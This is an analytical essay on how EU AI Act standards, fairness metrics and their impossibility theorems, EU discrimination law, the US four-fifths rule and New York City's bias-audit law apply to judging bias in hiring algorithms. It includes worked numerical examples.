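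Fundamental rights fit the method less easily than injuries do. In the quality management draft, CEN-CENELEC borrowed a definition of severity from the work on prEN 18228 and added that it doesn't imply a numerical measure. For rights, the provider should consider how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether it can be remedied, and whether children or others at particular risk are among those affected. These considerations are sensible, but two careful people could weigh them differently, and the result of comparing a risk with a criterion would then depend on who assessed it.

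The draft on bias, prEN 18283, sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias, whether it comes from the data or from the design of the model. Its scope has an important qualifier. According to StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, a summary on a site about European standardisation, it includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", in the context of the Act. (The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, here the employer.)

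Some such qualifier is necessary because a ranking system exists to treat applicants differently, by favouring those who can do the job. But if the specification includes a preference for applicants without employment gaps, the disadvantage to parents follows from something the vendor and the employer wanted, so on a literal reading it could fall outside the standard. The reference to the Act presumably limits this, since Article 10 covers biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination whether or not the vendor wanted them. Much will depend on the wording of the final requirements and on which fairness metrics they include.

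### A voluntary framework from the United States

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Organisations may adopt this guidance in whole or in part, but doing so creates no legal presumption of compliance. The framework groups its recommendations under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage, and lists desired outcomes for each. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated fairness and bias and documented the results.

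NIST says that its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" and leaves organisations to set their own. prEN 18228 does the same, largely because both are meant to work for any kind of AI system. However, nobody can fail the NIST framework, because it contains no "shall" requirements. A provider that claims to follow prEN 18228, once it is final, will have to show that it set criteria and applied them. In July 2024 NIST added a companion document on generative AI, which ETUC's newsletter recommends to European readers, but it is also voluntary.

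### Which requirements can a provider meet in full?

The table below sorts nine requirements by what an assessor would need to reach a finding. The requirements come from the Act unless another source is cited.

| Requirement | What the assessor needs |
|---|---|
| The system can automatically record events (Article 12) | A look at the system and its log |
| The provider has a written strategy for compliance (EN 18286, 2025 draft) | The document |
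| The instructions state the accuracy level and metric (Article 15) | The instructions |
| Tests use metrics and thresholds defined in advance (Article 9) | The provider's thresholds and the test results |
| Data meet the organisation's own quality requirements (ISO/IEC 42001) | The organisation's requirements and the data |
| Residual risk is acceptable (Article 9) | A judgement about how much risk people should bear |
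| Data are sufficiently representative (Article 10) | A judgement about which groups matter and how closely the data must match them |
| Measures against bias are appropriate (Article 10) | A judgement about what counts as bias and how much effort is enough |
| Accuracy and robustness are appropriate (Article 15) | A judgement about how many errors this use can tolerate |

A provider can fully meet the first three requirements, and an assessor can verify this, but none of them limits how badly the system may behave. For example, a vendor that prints "61% accurate" in its instructions has declared the system's accuracy as fully as one that prints "98%".

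For the next two, the finding depends on a number that the provider chose. An assessor can establish that the system met the threshold the provider recorded. This has some value, because a regulator, customer or court can then ask the provider to defend that threshold. Article 9 and ISO/IEC 42001 also limit the choice, since the threshold must suit the system's purpose and the data requirements must suit the organisation's use. But deciding whether a threshold is suitable, and not only whether the system met it, again requires judgement.

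The remaining requirements are the ones people usually have in mind when they ask whether a system is fair or safe. Standards can make them easier to check by turning them into a comparison with a recorded number. Under prEN 18228, for instance, an assessor would judge whether the residual risk is acceptable against criteria the provider had recorded. This makes the assessment more reproducible, but it leaves the provider to make the hard decision about how much risk is acceptable.

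A requirement can legitimately depend on judgement. Inspectors and courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. But this limits what a buyer can infer from compliance. If two ranking systems both comply with Article 15, the buyer knows that somebody found each one's accuracy appropriate, but has to read the instructions to find out how accurate each one is.

### Who should set the thresholds?

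Bisconti and Galisai want general standards to define how to measure a property and what evidence to keep, and standards for particular uses to set the thresholds. A standard for clinical decision support, for example, could use the general tests and require a minimum rate of correctly identified patients, with reliable confidence estimates across specified demographic groups. A rail standard could use the same tests with quite different limits. Laboratories would need only one set of methods, and experts in each field would decide which errors are acceptable. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the authority for the sector and the authority for AI might each assume the other is responsible for a particular control.

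In early 2026, international committees were voting on whether to start a document about identifying and treating bias in AI used by healthcare organisations. In the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council stated that the Commission should request standards for companies that must satisfy both the AI Act and an EU product law. Such standards should help makers of medical devices and machinery. They won't help the vendor of the ranking system, because hiring software has no product law of its own and therefore no existing safety standards to which AI limits could be added.

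Who should write sector standards is also an open question. In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) object that the Act hands difficult value questions, such as how to assess and reduce bias, to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They describe a dilemma that other commentators have also raised. Standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to answer these questions themselves, but if they wait for groups with opposed interests to agree, agreement may never come. The result could be standards too vague to guide anyone, or too rigid for the variety of systems and values they must cover.

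Davis and Schmidt concede that standards bodies can draw on expertise that legislators lack and can revise their documents faster than parliaments revise laws, and that companies gain legal certainty from standards. They also find it easier to criticise the reliance on standards than to replace it.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, took a similar objection to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It complained that large technology companies dominate the drafting committee, that the committee's minutes are secret, and that the public can't find out whom its experts work for. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. She wrote in her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about the right level of safety and protection of rights, as well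 as technical choices. She also noted that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way for a company to show compliance, and that the EU's Court of Justice regards such standards as part of EU law.

The European Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to take an active part in the drafting, because the work needs people with technical and industrial experience and companies are the main users of the standards. Seven Commission officials observe the committee but do not draft or vote. Anyone may comment on a draft during its public enquiry. Organisations for consumers, trade unions, small businesses and the environment take part with EU funding, and the small-business organisation chairs the group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent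 experts made up more than half of the committee.

That last figure is uncertain. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants answered the survey, and warns that they may not be representative. If just over half of the 146 came from outside industry and everyone who didn't answer worked for a company, the true share would be about 38%. The Commission couldn't check the share because the committee's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. The number of participants from each group is also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, which few charities can afford, and the Commission acknowledges that the cost and length of the process remain obstacles for such groups.

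Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and meaningfully reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

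The ombudsman's decision answers the complaint about how the Commission supervises the process. It doesn't settle whether a private committee should decide how much bias or risk people should accept, and an ombudsman who investigates maladministration could hardly have settled that. The committee has left part of that choice to vendors by omitting risk levels from prEN 18228. It thereby avoids being accused of imposing its values on the public, but vendors are less accountable than the committee to rejected applicants and have more to gain from a loose limit.

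A public body could set the limits instead. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" where harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, and providers that follow them get the same presumption of conformity. The Commission told Anjinho that it was not planning to write any, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 rules on European standardisation. Adach was writing for OpenForum Europe, a think tank that welcomed the proposal's publication.

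## Can a standard demand that a system be fair?

Anyone who writes a rule limiting bias, whether a private committee or the European Commission, first has to define fairness. Researchers measure it with fairness metrics, which compare a system's decisions or errors across groups of people. There are more than twenty of these metrics, and a system that satisfies one popular metric exactly often cannot satisfy another.

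### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose the employer interviews everyone whom the ranking system places above a cut-off, and later finds out which applicants were qualified for the job, including those it turned away. Each applicant then belongs in one of four boxes:

| | Interviewed | Not interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | True positive | False negative |
| Not qualified | False positive | True negative |

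The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants who get an interview, and the false negative rate is the share who don't, so the two add up to 100%. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants who get an interview. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of interviewees who are qualified. A false positive in hiring helps the applicant, but in a court that uses a risk score, it can mean a harsher sentence for someone who would never have reoffended.

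Most fairness metrics require one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. The table applies six common criteria to men and women, mostly following the definitions in Brookings' *Fairness in machine learning*. It also marks which criteria have their own heading in ISO/IEC technical report TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021).

| Criterion | What must hold | Own heading in TR 24027 |
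|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of men and women get interviews | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate is the same | Yes |
| Equalised odds | The true and false positive rates are both the same | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Precision is the same | No |
| Calibration | Of the applicants to whom the system gives a 70% chance of being qualified, 70% are, among men and among women | No |
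| Individual fairness | Similar applicants get similar results, whatever their group | No |

TR 24027 also has headings for "predictive equality", which usually means equal false positive rates, and "Other metrics". It is a technical report, so it describes ways to measure bias but doesn't require a vendor to pass any of them.

Each criterion matches a reasonable complaint. A qualified woman who is not offered an interview cares about the true positive rate, while a manager who interviews many unsuitable candidates cares about precision. Demographic parity ignores qualifications, and *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) notes the usual objection that groups with different levels of "merit" can then receive the same expected outcome. But ignoring qualifications also means that nobody has to decide who was qualified, which is an advantage when the employer never sees rejected applicants at work.

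Individual fairness, which sounds the most natural, requires someone to decide what makes two applicants similar. Know-Center, an Austrian research centre, points out in a white paper that a person may have less experience because earlier employers discriminated against them. A system that treats equally experienced people alike would then pass on that discrimination.

### Why the criteria conflict

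Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, A and B. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 200 are, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. The system selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it selects from each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants interviewed | 400 | 160 |
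| All applicants interviewed | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The system satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly. It fails equalised odds because an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. It also fails demographic parity because it interviews 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

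The false positive rates follow from the other numbers. In a group of N people, let p be the base rate, PPV the precision, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The group has pN qualified members, and the system interviews (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every PPV true positives there are 1 − PPV false positives, so the number of false positives is (1 − FNR) × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the number of unqualified people, (1 − p)N, gives

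FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

In the example, the last two factors are 0.25 and 0.8 in both groups, and their product is 0.2. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives false positive rates of 20% and 5%. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and false negative rate, their false positive rates must also differ.

The vendor could equalise the false positive rates by giving up equal precision. If the system interviewed 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group, equalised odds would hold. It would then interview 320 people from group B, of whom 160 were qualified, so precision would be 50% in group B and 80% in group A.

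### What the theorems prove

The equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which responded to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both groups (equal precision). In the data, from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision made some difference in error rates unavoidable. Both sides were therefore factually correct, and they disagreed about which measure mattered.

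Chouldechova proved that when base rates differ between two groups, a yes-or-no classification can't have equal precision, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across them. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) shows that the only exceptions are systems that produce no true positives or no false positives. A system that never selects an unqualified applicant for an interview could therefore meet all three criteria, even if it overlooked half of the qualified applicants in each group.

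*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Its three conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. This is true whether an algorithm or a person gives the scores. When base rates are equal, the vendor could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score would be useless for choosing whom to interview.

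Both papers deal with outcomes that either happen or don't. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) extends a closely related conflict to systems with more than two possible outcomes, under mild conditions, so a vendor can't expect to avoid the conflict by adding a third category such as "maybe."

These theorems rule out certain combinations of criteria. A standard can still require one criterion in full, and sometimes two. The system in the example met both equal opportunity and predictive parity exactly. A standard can also require one criterion in full and allow only a small departure from another. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method that satisfies predictive parity while departing as little as possible from equalised odds.

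Smola and Smola prove that a system can satisfy any finite list of criteria and still violate another one, even when base rates are equal, so a longer checklist would not guarantee fairness. Each criterion compares one feature of the groups' data, and the groups can match on every listed feature but differ on one that nobody listed. This is a good reason not to print the word "fair" on a certificate, but a weaker reason to reject short lists, because every difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness in the proof, and many differences are harmless. In the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the two best-chosen criteria was already too small to measure.

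### Allowing a margin

Few people would call a system unfair because its error rates differed between groups by a tenth of a percentage point. But Kleinberg and colleagues showed that the fairness criteria can hold together almost exactly only if prediction is almost perfect or base rates are almost equal. Their result leaves open what a margin of several percentage points would allow.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, tested this on five real datasets about exams, loans, diabetes and American households. For 32 combinations of outcome and group, they used an optimiser to search for a selection of people whose precision, false positive rate and false negative rate were nearly equal across groups. To rule out perfect prediction, they required at least 30% of the people selected to be mistakes. The optimiser found such a selection in 29 of the 32 cases, for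 at least some selection sizes. With a margin of five percentage points, solutions existed when the groups' base rates differed by up to ten points, and sometimes twenty.

The base rates themselves mattered, as well as the gap between them. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% in rural areas and 9% in towns, the optimiser found no solution. For American commuting times, the gap between racial groups was larger, at almost 21 points, but the rates were nearer to 50% and solutions existed for a wide range of selection sizes.

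These results show that suitable selections exist, but the optimiser that found them knew everyone's true outcome. A vendor needs a model that can make such selections without knowing it, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find one. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, come closer with a method that adjusts a finished model's outputs. They report that it improved demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together, with little loss of performance.

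A margin can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose the employer in the example has room for only 175 interviews, and the system now finds 20% of the qualified applicants in each group, still with 80% precision. The equation gives false positive rates of 5% for group A and 1.25% for group B. The gap has shrunk to less than four points only because the employer interviewed fewer people, but the system would now pass a five-point limit on the differences in all three rates. An unqualified applicant from group A is still four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

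A standard therefore has to state whether its limit applies to the difference between two rates or to their ratio. American employment practice has long applied a ratio test, called the four-fifths rule, to selection rates. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains that under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's rate is 40% of group A's, so the system would fail the test.

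### What exact parity would cost

If the employer had 700 interviews to offer and a perfect ranking system, it could interview all 700 qualified applicants, 500 from group A and 200 from group B. To reach demographic parity with the same number of interviews, it would have to interview 350 people from each group. Since group B has only 200 qualified applicants, 150 unqualified people from group B would get an interview and 150 qualified people from group A would lose theirs.

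With only 40 interviews to offer, the employer could choose 20 qualified people from each group and interview nobody unqualified. Parity would still affect which qualified people got an interview, but the employer might lose nothing. So how much the employer loses depends on the number of interviews as well as the base rates.

Smola and Smola derive a general lower limit for imperfect systems. The gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by either group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. The version of the example that satisfied equalised odds had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and the base rates were 30 points apart, so the limit is 60% of 30 points, or 18 points. Its selection rates were 50% and 32%, exactly 18 points apart. To remove that gap while keeping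 equalised odds, the vendor would have to make qualified applicants no more likely than unqualified ones to get an interview.

This assumes the base rates are right. If the 20% figure came from decisions by managers who had underrated group B for years, equal selection rates might correct a mistake with no real drawback.

Making the numbers equal doesn't guarantee better treatment, though. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured it with data from an audit study. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines systems that warn universities about struggling students. It finds that adjustments can satisfy the metrics on an administrator's dashboard while the burden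 of errors stays the same or gets worse.

### What discrimination law prohibits

A vendor might look to EU discrimination law for a definition of fairness. Part of that law looks like a plain prohibition. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin, and the law allows it only in a few listed cases. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) write in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that direct discrimination does not require intent.

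An auditor could check that the ranking system doesn't use applicants' sex as an input, but that wouldn't rule out direct discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a decision based on pregnancy is direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. A CV-screening tool that Amazon developed, and says it never used, marked down CVs that mentioned a women's chess team or a women's college. Weerts and colleagues argue that a court could treat this as direct or indirect discrimination, and that the boundary between the two is contested.

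Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The court found evidence of it in a rule requiring police recruits to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. An employer can justify such a rule if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but the employer must use a less discriminatory alternative if one would achieve the same aim. A vendor's system could therefore be lawful even if it fails a statistical test, and a vendor whose system passes the test could still lose in court because a less discriminatory alternative was available.

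The law sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage" either. In one case, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met a condition for compensation after dismissal, and the court thought this did not appear to show a considerably smaller percentage of women. The women's rate was 89% of the men's, so the condition would also have passed the American four-fifths rule. But Weerts and colleagues find that the court doesn't use statistics consistently, so a standards committee can't simply take a numerical limit from its judgments.

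Trying to satisfy a fairness metric can lead a vendor to break discrimination law. A common way to reach equalised odds is to set a separate cut-off for each group, so two applicants with the same score can get different results because of their sex. This could be direct discrimination unless an exception applies, such as the rules that allow some measures in favour of an under-represented sex. A standard that required equalised odds would need to specify which methods a vendor may use to achieve it.

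*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) concludes that fairness can't and shouldn't be automated. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts, and Wachter and colleagues see this flexibility as an intended strength of the law. If vendors hard-code those choices, power passes from courts to developers.

"Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated" supports more standardization than its title suggests. It warns that flexibility can let "would-be discriminators" pick whichever metrics suit them, and it proposes that everyone report the same baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity. This statistic compares outcomes between groups after accounting for a relevant factor, such as the job people applied for. Judges would still interpret the result. A standard could likewise specify how to measure and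 report disparities without treating a low number as proof that the system is lawful.

### Are rights risks?

Some people object to any limit because they think rights should not be traded off like risks. If the ranking system denies a woman an interview because of her sex, she has been wronged, even if the vendor kept such cases below one in 200.

The law only partly supports this objection. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, describes fundamental rights as "neither absolute, hierarchical, nor quantifiable". Legislators and courts do weigh the right to non-discrimination against other rights, because it is not absolute, but they can't replace that judgment with a threshold, because rights are not quantifiable. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) observes that a risk-based law may either accept or refuse compromises of rights, and that the AI Act allows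 "acceptable" risk.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) argues that measuring risk is compatible with protecting rights if someone first weighs the possible harm to rights against the system's purpose. Some uses fail at that point, such as emotion recognition in the workplace, which the Act prohibits. Measuring risk helps with the uses that remain.

This seems the better view, but it supports tolerances for only some failures. A standard could sensibly allow a small difference in error rates that persists after the vendor has tried to remove it, but not allow the vendor to deliberately mark women down in one case out of 200, since the law already prohibits each of those decisions.

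### Certificates that name their definition

Know-Center accepts that nobody can certify an application as fair in general, and proposes certifying it as "fair in the following sense" instead. The developer first works out which groups its system might treat unfairly, where customers will use it, what the law there requires and how fair the existing process is. The developer then chooses a definition of fairness and explains the choice. The certifier reviews that reasoning, computes the metrics, examines the application and writes a report that an ordinary user can understand.

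For the ranking system, such a certificate might state that qualified men and women who applied for warehouse jobs reached the interview stage at rates within two percentage points of each other. A buyer can understand this claim, and a critic can try to prove it wrong.

Others have worked on parts of such a scheme. In *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence*, Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues (2021) proposed criteria that a system should meet before it enters service and procedures for monitoring it afterwards. The engineering association IEEE has been drafting P3198, a standard that includes definitions of fairness, matching metrics and test cases, according to *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025).

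The weakness of these certificates is that the developer picks the definition of fairness. Meding describes "fairness hacking", in which people choose a favourable metric to create the impression that an algorithm is fair. The vendor in the example could truthfully advertise equal opportunity and predictive parity without mentioning its selection rates. A certifier who reviews the choice might object, but only with an agreed basis for calling it a bad one.

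### Who may choose the criterion?

Brookings leaves the choice of fairness criteria to a system's designers, ideally before release and with help from users and other stakeholders. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a standard under which the user selects the criteria and sees the results on a dashboard, next to a disclaimer that "no AI is completely unbiased". Under either approach, people can choose a criterion that suits the setting. But if the "user" is the employer, rejected applicants have no say under either approach unless somebody invites them to take part.

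Knowing what a system will be used for narrows the choice of fairness criterion. Chouldechova thinks demographic parity is well suited to employment but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Smola and Smola similarly suggest that equal selection rates may matter most in hiring and equal error rates in criminal justice. Neither paper shows that the people affected agree, and applicants from a group with a higher base rate may well disagree.

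If a standard for hiring tools named a single fairness criterion, it could still require vendors to publish the rates used in other criteria. A vendor could also report a criterion it preferred, but could not substitute it for the one it had failed. Because the choice of criterion determines who bears the errors, it should be made by a body that answers to both applicants and employers, such as a legislature or a public equality authority.

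## How is bias measured, and what does a pass show?

Even if a legislature told the vendor to compare selection rates, an auditor would still need a rule for turning a year of applications into a finding. The best known is the American four-fifths rule, under which the auditor flags any group selected at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. A system that selects 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of exactly 0.80, so the auditor would not flag it.

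### The four-fifths rule in US law

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted together in 1978. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and generally don't regard a higher ratio as evidence. The text doesn't cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths. A ratio above four-fifths can still count as evidence if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged some groups from applying. A ratio below it may not count if the difference is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

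A high ratio therefore never guaranteed that an employer would win a case, and an employer with a low ratio could defend its selection method by showing that it was related to the job. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, applied the same approach to software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), where it called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb.

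The rule lost much of its official support in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that an employer who can be liable for unequal results alone has a reason to select people by race to make the results equal. One of its examples was the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The vote was 2–1 on 8 December and covered the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026).

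Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the law behind the rule, still allows claims over practices that put a group at a disadvantage without a sufficient business reason, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring them, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained when the EEOC announced its plans in July. The EEOC also said its action would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Courts may also continue to consult them. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 therefore still has a legal problem, but the main federal agency no longer provides a numerical threshold for identifying it.

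An international standard would also have trouble adopting the four-fifths rule. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and one thought that deploying a standard based on the rule would be illegal in the UK. Calculating the ratio is presumably legal there, but legal risk is more likely to arise when a vendor raises women's scores to reach 0.80.

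### How many applicants does a verdict need?

The measured ratio is an estimate of how the system treats applicants in general, and chance affects it. Auditors can express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated so that about 95% of such intervals would contain the true ratio if they repeated the exercise many times. For selection rates p₁ and p₂ in groups of n₁ and n₂ applicants, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

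SE = √[(1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)]

The interval runs from the ratio multiplied by e^(−1.96 × SE) to the ratio multiplied by e^(1.96 × SE). With 1,000 men, 1,000 women and selection rates of 50% and 40%, the two terms under the root are 0.001 and 0.0015, so the standard error is 0.05 and the interval is about 0.73 to 0.88. With 100 of each and the same selection rates, the interval is about 0.59 to 1.09. The smaller sample is compatible with a system that selects women at about 59% of the men's rate and with one that slightly favours women.

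A standard that sets a limit of 0.80 has to specify whether the limit applies to the estimate or to the interval. The table compares three possible tests. A system passes the "estimate" test if its measured ratio is at least 0.80. It passes the "strict" test only if the whole interval is at or above 0.80, and it passes the "lenient" test unless the whole interval is below 0.80.

| Selection rates | Applicants per group | Ratio | 95% interval | Estimate | Strict | Lenient |
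|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 45% | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.99 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 50% and 45% | 100 | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.21 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 50% and 40% | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.73 to 0.88 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 50% and 40% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.09 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 50% and 35% | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 50% and 35% | 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.97 | Fail | Fail | Pass |

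Having too little data hurts the vendor under the strict test. A system with rates of 50% and 45% needs about 620 applicants in each group to pass, and a small employer may never have that many. Under the lenient test, too little data hurts applicants instead, because it takes about as many to fail a system with rates of 50% and 35%. The lenient test also gives vendors a reason to collect as little data as possible.

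Testing the estimate alone avoids both problems but produces many false alarms in small samples. If a system's true selection rate is 20% for both men and women, and 100 of each apply, chance alone will push one group's observed rate below four-fifths of the other's about four times in ten. With 1,000 of each, this happens less than twice in a hundred. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) gives reasons for caution in using the rule. A standard could reasonably set a minimum sample size and let the auditor report that there was too little data to decide.

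The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If a first-round filter lets through 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But the filter rejects 2% of men and 10% of women, so a woman is five times as likely to be rejected.

### Gaps and errors in the data

These intervals account only for chance variation in who applied. They assume that the auditor knows each applicant's group, but many applicants decline to state it. For example, 900 men and 900 women might state their sex, and the employer might interview 50% of those men and 40% of those women. Another 100 men and 100 women, a tenth of all applicants, leave the question blank, and the employer interviews 90 of them. The true ratio depends on how many of those 90 are women. If all 90 are women, the overall interview rate is 45% for both sexes and the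 ratio is 1.00. If all 90 are men, the rates are 54% for men and 36% for women, and the ratio is 0.67, a clear failure.

American regulators may soon have less demographic data. On the day it voted on the guidelines, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to end a 1966 requirement that large companies report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The chair, Andrea Lucas, argues that companies have misused the data to favour some groups, and that the agency can still subpoena records. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so nobody could have used them to calculate a ranking system's selection rates, but investigators did use them to decide which employers to examine. Another proposal on the July agenda would affect bias audits more directly, by ending the duty to keep records that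 allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity.

Even with complete data, an audit can miss unfairness to people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply from each of two ethnic groups, and the system selects 60 men and 40 women from the first group for interviews but 40 men and 60 women from the second. Half of all men, half of all women and half of each ethnic group get interviews, so an auditor who checks sex and ethnicity separately finds selection-rate ratios of 1.00. Across the four combinations of sex and ethnicity, the ratio of the lowest selection rate to the highest is 0.67.

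Checking combinations of characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, quickly leads to small groups. If a system selects 12 of 30 women from a minority and 150 of 300 men from the majority, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.51 to 1.26. Selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.73, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.87. The more such groups an auditor compares, the more likely at least one is to fall below 0.80 by chance.

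Metrics that depend on who was qualified, such as equal opportunity, can also mislead when the record of who was qualified is wrong. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants in each of two groups could do the job, but managers, whose ratings stand in for the truth, rate all 400 as qualified in group A and only 300 in group B. A system trained on those ratings might select exactly the 700 people the managers approved. Measured against the ratings, it makes no mistakes in either group, yet it misses a quarter of the qualified people in group B. The system would fail the cruder four-fifths rule, which doesn't use the ratings, because its selection rates are 40% and 30%, a ratio of 0.75, below the required 0.8.

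However, the four-fifths rule does not measure whether the system selects the right people. A coin toss would pass, given enough applicants. Consumer Reports' *NYC Algorithmic Transparency Law is Falling Short of Its Goals* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored six out of nine for competence in English. Such an app might well give men and women equal scores, even though the scores would be meaningless.

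### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of measurement. The city council passed it in 2021, and it has applied since July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to hire or promote people in the city must have had the tool independently audited within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

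The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects people, this is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, like the ranking system, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The two methods can give very different results. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

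The rules address some of the data problems. The summary must state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or ethnicity was unknown. The auditor may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still publish that category's numbers. The rules don't require a confidence interval for the ratio.

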